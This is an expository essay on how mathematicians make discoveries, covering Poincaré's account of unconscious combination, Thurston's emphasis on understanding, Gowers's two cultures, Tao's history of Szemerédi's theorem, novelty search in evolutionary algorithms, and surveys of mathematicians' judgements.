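### Blind combination and a taste for order

Poincaré took the sudden ideas as signs of long unconscious work, but he found it hard to see how such work could produce good ideas. Anyone can combine known mathematical facts, and nearly all the combinations are worthless. "Invention is discernment, choice," he said, but he then withdrew part of the remark, because the mathematician does not look through all the combinations, which would take more than a lifetime. The worthless ones never come to mind. He compared the inventor to an examiner who sees only the candidates who have passed an earlier examination.

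Poincaré preferred to think that the unconscious mind forms combinations blindly and in great numbers, and that mathematicians become aware of only the few that stir their feeling for beauty. He admitted that he would hate to accept the other possibility, that the unconscious has better judgement than the conscious mind and forms only promising combinations. He considered an arrangement beautiful if its parts are so well ordered that the mind can take in the whole without effort while still seeing the details. He thought such an arrangement was likely to reveal a mathematical law, so the beautiful combinations would also be the useful ones. In the French text, he says that the ideas that arrive suddenly seem to result from a "premier triage", or first sorting, which the usual English translation renders less precisely as "first impression".

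His evidence was his own mistakes. Sometimes a sudden idea that he felt completely certain about turned out to be false, and he noticed that it would nearly always have been elegant if true. We would expect this if the ideas had been selected for elegance rather than truth. He gives no examples of the false ideas, however.

For this theory to work, the sense of beauty must be very selective. Suppose a mathematician knows 1,000 relevant ideas. They make 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Someone who examined one combination a second without stopping would need nearly six days for the pairs and more than five years for the triples. Now suppose that ten of the pairs are valuable. A filter that let all ten through and stopped 99 per cent of the others would still let through about 5,000 worthless pairs. For half of the pairs that come to mind to be valuable, the filter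 could let through only ten worthless pairs, or about one in 50,000. Combining ideas is therefore the easy part, and a theory of invention explains very little unless it explains the selection.

Poincaré saw that even the unconscious could hardly form every combination, and that a small random sample would probably miss the good ones. He proposed that conscious work limits which combinations form. He imagined ideas as atoms hooked to a wall. Working on a problem unhooks some of them, and they keep moving after the work stops, colliding with one another and with atoms still on the wall, so every new combination contains at least one idea the mathematician had been working with.

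If conscious work has unhooked 20 of the 1,000 ideas, 19,790 pairs contain at least one of them, or 4 per cent of the total. The number of triples falls from about 166 million to just under 10 million. If all ten valuable pairs are among the 19,790, the sense of beauty now has to reject all but about one in 2,000 of the worthless pairs. Preparation has made this task 25 times easier, but the sense of beauty still does most of the selecting. The figures are invented, and real ideas do not come in countable units, but the proportions would be similar for any large stock of ideas.

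Poincaré believed that the unconscious never does calculations. Nobody goes to bed thinking about two numbers and wakes up with their product. A sudden idea gives a starting point for a calculation, which the mathematician has to carry out awake.

### Wallas, Hadamard and the four stages

Poincaré's main evidence was a single episode in his own life. Graham Wallas, an English political scientist, turned reports like his into a general scheme of four stages in *The Art of Thought* (1926). In preparation, people investigate a problem from every side. In incubation, they stop thinking about it consciously. In illumination, the idea appears, and in verification, they test it and work it out. Wallas took the first three stages from a speech in which the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described how his own ideas came to him, and added verification.

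The episode during Poincaré's military service fits the scheme well. He was stuck on a specific difficulty, did other things for a while, and worked out the solution some time after it came to him. The omnibus episode at Coutances fits less well, because the idea answered a question he does not say he had been asking, namely which geometry his transformations belonged to. Before his walk on the cliffs, he had been stuck on a problem about whole numbers, but the idea that came to him there was a link to different work.

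The fullest collection of testimony is Jacques Hadamard's *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Hadamard, one of the two mathematicians who proved the prime number theorem in 1896, wrote the book because of Poincaré's lecture. He also reports that a noise once woke him abruptly, and a solution he had long been looking for appeared at once, in a direction quite different from any he had tried.

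A simpler explanation of such cases is that the mathematician was tired and rest helped. Poincaré considered this but thought unconscious work more probable. Hadamard pointed out that rest could explain why someone succeeds on returning to their desk, but not why Poincaré had an idea while boarding an omnibus, when he was not working. Another possibility is that a break lets a person forget an approach that was leading nowhere. Hadamard's example does little to exclude this, because we would expect a new direction from someone who had slept and forgotten the old ones. Deciding between these explanations takes laboratory experiments, since the person who has the idea cannot tell them apart.

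Hadamard also examined what thinking is made of, and reported that words were absent from his mind when he was really thinking. As he went through Euclid's proof that there is a prime above 11, he saw a confused mass, which stood for the primes up to 11. A point far from the mass stood for their product, and a second point just beyond the first stood for the product plus 1. The new prime was a place somewhere between the mass and the first point. The picture contained none of the reasoning, but he used it to keep the whole argument in view at once, much as Poincaré said he could follow a long proof because he felt the order of its steps. Albert Einstein told Hadamard in a letter that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, which worked by combining images. Pólya was an exception, and said a decisive idea often came to him together with a well-chosen word.

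These reports make testimony weaker evidence against planning. A mathematician who thinks in vague pictures may have some sense of where a step would lead but be unable to report it afterwards as a forecast.

Before Hadamard's survey, a mathematician named Maillet asked colleagues whether they had ever solved a problem in a dream. Most of the 69 who answered had never had a mathematical dream or had dreamed nonsense. The journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* then sent out more than 30 questions about working habits. Poincaré said that most of the answers agreed with him. Hadamard objected that most of the replies came from people unknown to later mathematicians, and that the journal had asked about successes but not failures. The second objection applies to nearly all the evidence for this view, because mathematicians remember the walks on which they solved a problem and nobody counts the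 others.

For *Mathematical Discovery: Hadamard Resurrected* (2004), Peter Liljedahl put some of Hadamard's questions to prominent mathematicians, and 25 replied. Many had experienced sudden ideas, but they also credited luck and conversations with colleagues, which hardly appear in Poincaré's account. Bharath Sriraman interviewed five mathematicians for *The Characteristics of Mathematical Creativity* (2004) and concluded that their work generally followed the four stages. This agreement across a century is some evidence, but less than it seems, because both researchers took questions from the earlier surveys, and mathematicians who have read Poincaré know what a discovery is supposed to feel like.

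### An idea that nobody forecast

Poincaré's idea on the omnibus at Coutances is the best evidence in his story against the planning model. A person can look ahead from a step only after thinking of it, and what came to Poincaré was the step itself. It came, in his words, "without anything in my former thoughts seeming to have paved the way". He had no list of geometries to compare with his transformations, and he did not pick Lobachevsky's because it looked the most promising. He was certain of the idea before he had checked it, and he worked out its uses last, which is nearly the opposite of the order a planner would follow.

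The argument holds even without the omnibus story. People can rank only the options they have thought of, however well they forecast and rank. In research, the useful option is often one that nobody has thought of yet, so something other than ranking has to supply it.

Poincaré also said that he would make a poor chess player. He would see that a move was dangerous, consider several others, reject them for other reasons, and then play the first move because he had forgotten the danger. He used this example to explain how he could follow long proofs with an ordinary memory, not how he found them. Still, if discovery depended on searching many moves ahead, such poor lookahead should have held him back, yet he became one of the greatest mathematicians in history.

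His remark about multiplication counts against the idea that he was planning ahead without knowing it. Planning ahead would mean following several possible steps to their consequences and comparing the results. That is a long calculation, and he believed that the unconscious never completes one.

The defender has a better reply in Poincaré's own account of preparation. He insisted that sudden ideas "never happen except after some days of voluntary effort". In his picture of ideas as atoms, the mathematician unhooks those "from which we might reasonably expect the desired solution", which is a loose forecast. His theory therefore includes planning, but only in choosing the ideas, not in combining them. At Coutances, he had chosen only half of the ideas this way. He had been working on the transformations, but by his own account he had not been thinking about non-Euclidean geometry, which was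 the other half.

The sense of beauty may also involve a little forecasting. Poincaré wrote that a well-ordered whole "makes us foresee a mathematical law". If the feeling of beauty is a learned guess about what will prove useful, it partly serves as a forecast, but it is still a heuristic and not a calculation of what will follow from the idea.

### The manuscripts and letters

Poincaré was describing events from 28 years earlier, and he told the story to support a theory. But much of his work from that summer survives. He sent the Academy a memoir on 28 May 1880 and supplements on 28 June, 6 September and 20 December, and he wrote letters to Fuchs in between. The historian Jeremy Gray compares the lecture with these documents in *Poincaré and the idea of a group* (2012).

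They support the outline of the story. In the first of his *Trois suppléments sur les fonctions fuchsiennes* (1997), Poincaré explains that studying his group of transformations means doing Lobachevsky's geometry, so he must have had the omnibus idea by 28 June. Gray thinks it probably came between 12 and 19 June, while de la Harpe puts it before 12 June. If de la Harpe is right, the first discoveries came in quick succession, which is not quite the impression the lecture gives. Gray places the walk on the cliffs in August, because Poincaré could deal only with triangles until at least 30 July.

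The documents also make the sudden ideas look less sudden. The May memoir already contained the net of curved triangles inside a circle and a simple transformation that straightened their sides. As Gray points out, the straightened picture is the map of the non-Euclidean plane that the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami had described. Poincaré had therefore drawn the map some weeks before he recognised what it was. The idea on the cliff walk was similar, because he had been studying quadratic forms such as x² + y² − z² in his work on number theory. In each case he already had both halves of the connection, had worked on at least one of them recently, and needed only to notice that they matched. This fits his theory of combination rather well, but it makes the leap shorter than his phrase about his former thoughts suggests.

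Poincaré may also have remembered the deliberate work as easier than it was. In the lecture he says he formed his series "without difficulty". The first supplement expresses a Fuchsian function as one series divided by another. But it also introduces a different family of series, meant to do for the new functions what the usual series do for elliptic ones, and Poincaré admits there that he had not been able to get the results he expected from them. If these were an early attempt at the theta-Fuchsian series, his 1908 account leaves out some of the struggle.

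The geometry's contribution is harder to judge. Nabonnand (2016), in *Henri Poincaré and his "model" of hyperbolic geometry*, counts eight notes on Fuchsian functions that Poincaré published in the first half of 1881, only three of which mention non-Euclidean geometry. Poincaré kept saying that it had been vital to the discovery, but he hardly used it in his proofs. He probably did not exaggerate its role later to make a better story, because he called it "the real key to the problem" in a letter to the German mathematician Felix Klein on 15 June 1881, only a year after the omnibus. An idea that was vital to a discovery can be missing from the finished proof, which is one reason published papers are a poor guide to how mathematicians find things.

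The letters also support his claim to have been "very ignorant". On 22 June 1881 he told Klein that he had found certain results without suspecting that anyone had studied them before. On 27 June he wrote that he would have chosen a different name for the Fuchsian functions if he had known Hermann Schwarz's work. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Jules Henri Poincare* (2008) calls his ignorance of the literature "almost unbelievable".

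According to the Dictionary, Klein knew everything written about the special cases of these functions, and he had helped to clarify how to map non-Euclidean geometry onto ordinary space. Yet he never mentioned that geometry in his papers on the subject up to 1880. If having the right ideas in one well-prepared mind were enough to combine them, Klein should have published the connection first. Poincaré may have had a better sense of what fitted, or better luck. He also had a different purpose. Anantharaman, Béguin and colleagues, in *L'héritage scientifique d'Henri Poincaré*, say that his real motive was to solve linear differential equations, the subject of the prize. To do that he had to know whether his tiles overlapped, and he used non-Euclidean geometry to find out.

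## The third view: mathematicians explore in order to understand, and theorems follow

Poincaré started from a prize question and Wiles from a famous conjecture, so each could say what he was trying to settle. Other mathematicians report working for years without such a target. On the third view, much of the best mathematics begins this way. Mathematicians study examples, build theories and ask questions because they want to understand something, and the theorems come from that understanding.

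### Thurston's question

The best-known statement of this view is *On proof and progress in mathematics*, by the American topologist William Thurston (1993). People quote the essay so often that Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor have studied how they use it. Thurston asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He preferred this question to "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" because the latter presupposes that progress in mathematics consists of proving theorems.

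Thurston rejected a popular picture in which mathematicians start with axioms and a set of important questions, then look for a chain of deductions that settles each one. The Logic Theorist worked much like this, on questions its inventors took from Whitehead and Russell. Thurston objected that the picture does not explain where the questions come from.

It also fails to explain why mathematicians can be dissatisfied with a correct proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Thurston thought the proof caused controversy because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about whether the proof was right had little to do with it. He compared these people to beginning programmers who print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't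 really want the list.

His main example of understanding is the derivative, which measures how fast a function is changing. He lists seven ways to think about it. Here they are for the function x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6.

| Way of thinking | What it means for x² at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Infinitesimal | If x grows by a tiny amount h, x² grows by 6h + h². Dividing by h gives 6 + h, which is practically 6. |
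| Symbolic | A rule turns xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹, so x² becomes 2x, which is 6. |
| Logical | For any tolerance ε, however small, the ratio 6 + h is within ε of 6 whenever h is smaller than ε. |
| Geometric | The line that just touches the curve at this point has slope 6. |
| Rate | A car that covers t² metres in t seconds is going at 6 metres per second after 3 seconds. |
| Approximation | Near 3, x² is close to 9 + 6(x − 3). At 3.1 this gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. |
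| Microscopic | Under a powerful microscope, the curve looks like a straight line of slope 6. |

All seven give the same number, and Thurston notes that the differences between them start to disappear when they are written as formal definitions. But each can lead a mathematician to try different things next. For example, the idea of a best approximation extends easily to functions of many variables, while the slope of a single line does not. Thurston remembered spending a good deal of time on each idea and on reconciling it with the others. He thought the list could go on forever. His number 37 is a definition in terms of "the Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", which most people who can differentiate x² would not understand.

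### Foliations and three-dimensional spaces

Thurston supported his view with two episodes from his own career. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together like the pages of a book. He proved important theorems faster than he could write them up, including one that determines exactly which manifolds (spaces that look flat up close) can have a foliation.

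Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He did not believe it had run out of good questions. He attributed this partly to his papers, which relied on background that few readers shared and contained cryptic hints, such as a remark that one quantity "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also assumed that other people wanted answers. They did, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have theorems left to prove.

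His second subject was three-dimensional manifolds. Starting as an undergraduate, he built up an intuition over many years for those with hyperbolic geometry, the three-dimensional version of the non-Euclidean geometry that Poincaré recognised at Coutances. He accumulated constructions, examples and proofs. Eventually he conjectured that every three-dimensional manifold splits into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. Two or three years later he proved this geometrization conjecture for a large class of cases, the Haken manifolds. The work surprised topologists, because most of them regarded hyperbolic geometry as an obscure side branch.

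This time he put most of his effort into passing on his way of thinking. Every couple of months he sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars around the world studied them, and some reported spending three weeks on a single section. At a workshop in 1980 he found that some parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while for other parts it was the reverse. The papers containing the substance of the proof drew almost no response, but the subject flourished and other people found their own proofs. Thurston concluded that mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof.

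The two episodes are not a controlled comparison. The mathematical subjects differed, Thurston was better known by the second, and he was judging his own work. The foliations episode is also about what other mathematicians need from a theorem. We learn little from it about how Thurston found his own theorems, though he presumably understood foliations very well.

Geometrization is better evidence about discovery because the exploring came first. Thurston could not have worked backwards from the conjecture before he knew enough to state it. On the third view, people find concepts by exploring, often before they know of any theorem that requires them. This addresses the problem of missing concepts, which was a difficulty for the first view.

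Thurston's exploration produced the conjecture, but proving it took a long, directed effort. He says he spent a tremendous amount of effort on his own theorem. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture in full by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun. The programme uses an equation that evens out the curvature of a space, much as heat spreads through a metal bar.

### Softening the nut

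Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, described how he approached problems in a memoir, *Récoltes et Semailles*. In the English version of the passage on nLab, an online reference work for mathematicians, he compares a problem to a nut. It can be attacked with a hammer and chisel, but he preferred to leave it in water for weeks or months, until it would open under the pressure of a hand "like a perfectly ripened avocado". He also compared the unknown to a stretch of hard ground that the sea slowly surrounds. The water stands for general theory, which is developed until particular problems become easy.

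Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example that is small enough to follow in full. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, and in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². The product of two such numbers is always another one, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who multiplies out both sides can check this, but the proof leaves it a mystery why such an identity should exist.

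Avigad's second proof takes more preparation. It uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by a − bi gives a² + b², which mathematicians call the norm of a + bi. A line of algebra shows that multiplying two of these numbers also multiplies their norms. The theorem follows because a sum of two squares is a norm. For instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, which gives 65 = 4² + 7². Replacing 3 + 2i with 3 − 2i, which has the same norm, gives 8 − i and so 65 = 8² + 1². The second proof therefore also explains why there are two ways to write the product as a sum of two squares.

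Someone who understands that proof can get other theorems with little extra work. Replacing i with the square root of −2 changes the norm to a² + 2b², so a product of two numbers of that form has the same form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². A person who knew only the first proof would have to look for a new identity.

The example also links understanding to planning. Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities to think and reason. He cites Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, who argue that people understand a proof only if they can see it as the result of a rational plan. He also quotes Poincaré, who wrote that readers want a proof to show an intelligence "constantly conscious of the end to be attained". If they are right, understanding an area of mathematics includes being able to plan proofs in it, so the third view cannot treat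 understanding and planning as alternatives.

Grothendieck did have particular problems in mind. He developed much of his theory to prove the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems. His former student Pierre Deligne proved the last of them in the early 1970s. Deligne relied heavily on Grothendieck's theory, but he also needed an argument that Grothendieck had not planned on.

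### Theory-builders and problem-solvers

Mathematicians may give different accounts of research because they do it differently. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from about 2000, Gowers distinguishes people whose main aim is to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories. He asks readers whether the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most mathematicians would agree with both to some extent, but not equally.

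His example of a theory-builder is Michael Atiyah. When an interviewer asked in 1984 how he chose a problem to study, Atiyah replied that the question presupposed an answer. He moved around "in the mathematical waters", talked to people, and followed up whatever emerged. He said he had never started with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics". The contrasting example is Paul Erdős, who posed an enormous number of problems and solved many others, but whom people associate less with theory.

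Many others have divided mathematicians in similar ways. Drossbucket's blog post *two types of mathematician linkdump* (2017) collects several of these divisions, including Gian-Carlo Rota's "problem solvers and theorizers" and Freeman Dyson's "birds and frogs". None of them comes from a systematic study, but so many people have noticed similar differences that a single account of how mathematicians work is unlikely to fit all mathematicians.

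Whether understanding comes before theorems also depends on the subject. Gowers writes that graph theorists make no progress by "sitting in an armchair" and hoping for a deeper grasp of what graphs are. In his own field, combinatorics, understanding often comes from solving a problem.

One of his examples starts with N points, with a red or blue line between every two of them. If N is large enough, some k of the points must have only lines of one colour between them. To show that N has to be quite large before this must happen, Erdős needed a colouring that avoids it. He imagined colouring every line at random instead of designing one.

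With six points and k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four points, and six lines join any four. The chance that all six lines have the same colour is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1/32. The average number of one-coloured groups is therefore 15/32. Since the average is less than one, at least one colouring must have none. By the same argument, N has to be larger than about (√2)ᵏ.

Gowers says the result is famous because of the general principle mathematicians learned from it. The principle is that when the best example seems likely to be spread out evenly, a random choice will often work. Anyone who knows this can quickly solve problems that would otherwise look hopeless. Here the theorem came before the understanding, the reverse of the order in the third view.

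Gowers also spent many months trying to improve the upper limit on N, which was about 4ᵏ. Some mathematicians might have called the question a puzzle, but he cared about it because he thought an answer was almost bound to introduce a major new technique. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe replaced the 4 with a slightly smaller number, and they did need a new method. So problem-solvers may choose a problem because they expect to learn something from solving it, even if they can't say what.

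The two cultures do not correspond exactly to the first and third views. Gowers gives algebraic number theory as an example of a subject that requires knowing a great deal of existing theory, yet Wiles worked in it and pursued one target for eight years. Gowers says that his labels describe people's priorities and that nobody does only one kind of work.

### The story of Szemerédi's theorem

Exploration and problem-solving are also hard to separate in the history of a whole subject. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, tells one such history in *What is good mathematics?* (2007), and he took part in its last stage.

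An arithmetic progression is a list of numbers with equal gaps, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. In 1936 Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set of whole numbers with positive density contains progressions of every length. Positive density means roughly that the set includes some fixed share, however small, of all whole numbers. Erdős and Turán hoped, in part, to make progress on whether the primes contain such progressions.

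In 1953 Klaus Roth proved the conjecture for progressions of length three with Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves. He and many others tried for years to extend the method to length four, without full success. Endre Szemerédi went back to purely combinatorial arguments and proved the conjecture for every length in 1975. To do so, he found a new way to approximate very large graphs by simple ones, which turned out useful in many other problems.

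Mathematicians kept looking for new proofs after the first one settled the conjecture, which suggests they wanted more than to know whether it was true. Hillel Furstenberg found a completely different proof using ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Others worked towards a third proof based on hypergraphs. Gowers made the Fourier approach work by replacing Roth's idea of what it means for a set to look random. Tao counts four parallel proofs of the theorem.

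None of them settled the question about primes, because primes become too sparse. There are 25 primes among the first 100 numbers but only 78,498 among the first million, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Ben Green and Tao solved this by placing the primes inside a larger set that looks random, in which they make up a substantial share, and then showing that they behave as if they were dense. The proof borrowed ideas from several of the earlier ones. Tao describes it as very fortunate that Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had already constructed almost exactly the larger set he and Green needed, while studying the gaps between primes. The construction was in a paper that Goldston and Yıldırım had to retract because of an unrelated error.

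This story fits both the first view and the third. Mathematicians had the question about primes in 1936 and answered it about 70 years later. But many of the people whose work contributed to the answer were trying to do something else, or to understand a theorem that somebody had already proved, and no one in 1936 could have listed the steps.

Tao chose a successful example and told it with hindsight. He also describes how exploration can go wrong when researchers refine results for their own sake until a field "drifts aimlessly". He says it is hard to predict which work will lead to more good mathematics, but that people seem to have an indefinable sense that a piece of mathematics is "on to something". Like the "nose" for progress that Gowers described, this sense is a heuristic, though people use it to decide which subjects deserve attention as well as which steps to take in a proof.

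### Kepler's guesses and the supply of proofs

A sense of promise can mislead, so explorers need a way to check it. In *Terence Tao*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Tao to retell how Johannes Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion. In the 1590s Kepler noticed that six planets leave five gaps, and that there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. He proposed that the solids fit between the spheres of the planets. The idea was beautiful but wrong. It was off by about 10 per cent when he compared it with the observations that Tycho Brahe had spent decades collecting.

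Kepler kept trying for years and found that the planets move in ellipses and, much later, that the square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its distance. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year lasts √(5.2³), or about 11.9, Earth years. Patel suggested that Kepler was trying more or less random relationships until one worked. Tao agreed that he must have gone through many ideas, but said that guessing has to be "matched by an equal amount of verification". He thought Brahe deserved celebrating as well.

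Even a good fit can be luck. Kepler based his third law on only six planets. Johann Bode later fitted a different formula to the planets' distances, and it gave the right distances for Uranus and the asteroid Ceres but failed badly for Neptune. Kepler's solids also bear on Poincaré's theory of selection by beauty, since Kepler found them beautiful but they didn't fit Brahe's observations.

Mathematicians can check a guess with a proof, where an astronomer like Kepler needed observations. But a proof shows only that a statement is true, not that it is worth knowing, and this has become a practical problem now that AI can supply proofs in bulk. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) argues that the goals of mathematics used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a new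 technique, trained students and improved the theory, so the number of solved problems was a rough measure of progress on the other goals. If people or machines aim only to increase that number, the other goals may no longer advance with it.

Tao describes what mathematicians want from problem-solving, then revises his answer four times. He starts with solving as many problems as possible. That would reward wrong solutions, so he adds that someone must verify them. A machine could then produce a correct proof that nobody understands, so he adds that the proof must be clear to other mathematicians. He next adds that they must digest and accept it, and finally that they must work it into the standard theory of the subject. He quotes Thurston in support. He also expects mathematics to move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance.

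The abundance arrived within weeks, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), mathematicians around the world have been trying to digest them since. Their effort supports Thurston's claim that mathematicians want understanding, because people who wanted only answers would have no need to digest the papers. But the proofs came before human understanding of the problems, which counts against the idea that theorems have to follow from it. Tao points out that AI systems learned from theories that people had spent centuries digesting, so human understanding did come earlier in the process, though not understanding of these particular problems.

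### When a goal misleads

The accounts so far suggest that exploration can succeed where a direct approach fails. Joel Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, offer an explanation from computer science. They studied evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, and repeatedly make slightly altered copies of the best scorers. The score usually measures how close a candidate comes to the goal.

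Such a score can lead the search away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when the steps that lead to the goal score badly. An example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls their fingers apart. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step in the wrong direction.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for doing something new. The program records what each candidate does and compares it with the current population and with an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual in their day. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar ones, μ₁ to μₖ:

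ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Candidates with high scores reproduce, and those that score above a set threshold enter the archive. The program still checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but uses the result only to end the search.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The ordinary algorithm scored a robot by how close to the goal it finished, while novelty search scored it by how far it finished from the 15 nearest places where other robots had finished. In the hard maze, dead ends run towards the goal and the true route first leads away from it. A robot in a dead end beside the goal scores high under the ordinary algorithm but low under novelty search if many others have already stopped there.

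| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than rewarding them at random. In the medium maze, novelty search and the ordinary algorithm both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the ordinary algorithm about 56,000. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked farther, averaging 4.04 metres over 50 runs, against 2.88 for the ordinary algorithm.

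*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the general claim that the more ambitious a goal is, the less someone can learn from measuring how close they are to it. Lehman and Stanley turned this into advice: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." They extended the argument to human achievement in a 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. One of their examples is the vacuum tube, which early computers depended on, although its inventors were not trying to build a computer.

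Mathematics has cases that look similar. Taniyama and Shimura were not working on Fermat's theorem, and Goldston and Yıldırım were not looking for progressions. Roth's Fourier method resembles a dead end close to the goal. It was the first method to reach progressions of length three, but people then worked on it for years without reaching length four. Gowers eventually made it work for length four, so abandoning it for good would have been a mistake.

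### From mazes to mathematics

The maze's small size and its walls help novelty search, because a robot confined there soon runs out of new places to stop unless it gets better at finding its way. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze only five times in 100. The ordinary algorithm did no better, so this result doesn't favour pursuing the goal directly, but it does show that looking for novelty is not enough when the space is unbounded.

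Mathematics is unbounded in this way, since anyone can produce new true statements forever by adding larger and larger numbers. Without a target, Wang's program could not weed out the dull theorems. The success of novelty search depended on whether a robot had to learn something useful in order to do something new. A large number of possible behaviours was not enough to make it fail, since it still solved the enclosed maze when the program described each robot by 400 numbers instead of two.

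Someone also has to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished, which suits the task of reaching a place. When they compared robots only by distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in very different places could be equally far from the goal. So the method doesn't use the goal as a score, but it still depends on the designer knowing which differences matter. Mathematicians rely on taste to judge this, and the experiment doesn't explain where taste comes from.

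The experiment also bears less on planning than its slogan implies, because the ordinary algorithm never looked ahead. It rewarded robots for being near the goal. A planner with a map of the maze would have avoided the dead ends and taken the longer route. The experiment does undermine the habit of judging a step by how close to the goal it seems to lead. That is still a serious problem for the first view, because mathematicians have no map, and Gowers's "nose" for progress is such a judgement.

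Lehman and Stanley themselves warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is better than pursuing a goal. They suggest using it to find rough solutions, then searching for the goal directly to improve them. Work on geometrization followed a similar order, with years of exploration before the conjecture and a directed effort after it.

Thurston thought that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people think more clearly, and Atiyah called understanding his goal, so neither was collecting novelties. Mathematicians can aim at understanding, and they can often tell when they are getting closer to it, because results that used to look like coincidences begin to have a common explanation. But they cannot specify it in advance as they can a theorem, so pursuing it counts as planning only if they choose what to study by predicting what they will learn.

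## What observation of mathematicians at work shows

Atiyah said he had never started with a particular goal except understanding mathematics, while Yudkowsky thinks human mathematics is very much about goals. Each may be right about some mathematicians. To find out what most mathematicians do, researchers have surveyed larger numbers of them, filmed them at blackboards, and counted the comments they post while solving a problem together.

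Mathematical research is hard to observe. Computational Complexity's *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025) suggests a museum exhibit of mathematicians at work, like the window at the Smithsonian's natural history museum through which visitors watch scientists prepare fossils. Far more text and video exists on how to solve competition problems than on how to do research. Most studies have also used competition problems or exercises, because people can finish them in minutes or hours, whereas Wiles took eight years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

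### What testimony can establish

Authors have cited Thurston's essay on proof and progress more than 900 times, often as a description of how mathematicians in general work. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, object to this use. Thurston wrote the essay to defend himself after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that some mathematicians, including him, announced results before proving them in detail. Fifteen equally famous mathematicians also replied to Jaffe and Quinn, but hardly anyone quotes them. Thurston also warned readers not to assume that mathematicians share a single "firmly established theory and practice" of proof.

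Surveys suggest that he was right. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians how well each of twenty adjectives described a short proof from a book of famously elegant ones. The theorem is that if a finite set of points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The usual proof pairs each line through two or more of the points with each point off that line, and picks the pair with the smallest distance between them. Call this line L and this point P. If L contained three of the points, at least two would lie on the same side of the spot on L nearest to P, counting a point at the spot itself as being on either side. Of those two, the one nearer the spot would be closer to the line joining P to the other than P is to L, which is impossible because P and L were the closest pair.

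The mathematicians' answers fell into three groups. One group thought the proof beautiful, precise and useful, another found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the third rated it low on everything. Most of the mathematicians scored its beauty below the middle of the scale. When Inglis and Aberdein repeated the survey, they told half the participants which book the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who were told rated it more beautiful than those who were not.

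In Poincaré's theory, a sense of beauty picks out the ideas worth having. If mathematicians disagree about beauty, and a book's reputation can change their ratings, that sense looks like an unreliable filter. Poincaré could answer that each mathematician needs only a private taste that works in their own field, and that judging a finished proof is different from feeling that two ideas fit together.

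Mathematicians disagree about less subjective matters too. In another survey that Hanna and Larvor describe, 109 mathematicians judged an undergraduate-level proof of a standard fact in calculus. Twenty-nine called it valid and 80 called it invalid, and the 80 gave three different reasons. Some may have read the proof too quickly. Mathematicians still agree about a great deal, so Hanna and Larvor do not conclude that there is no common mathematical practice. They think a famous mathematician's opinion can give researchers a hypothesis to test but is weak evidence about mathematicians in general. Atiyah's remark is therefore better evidence about Atiyah than about other mathematicians.

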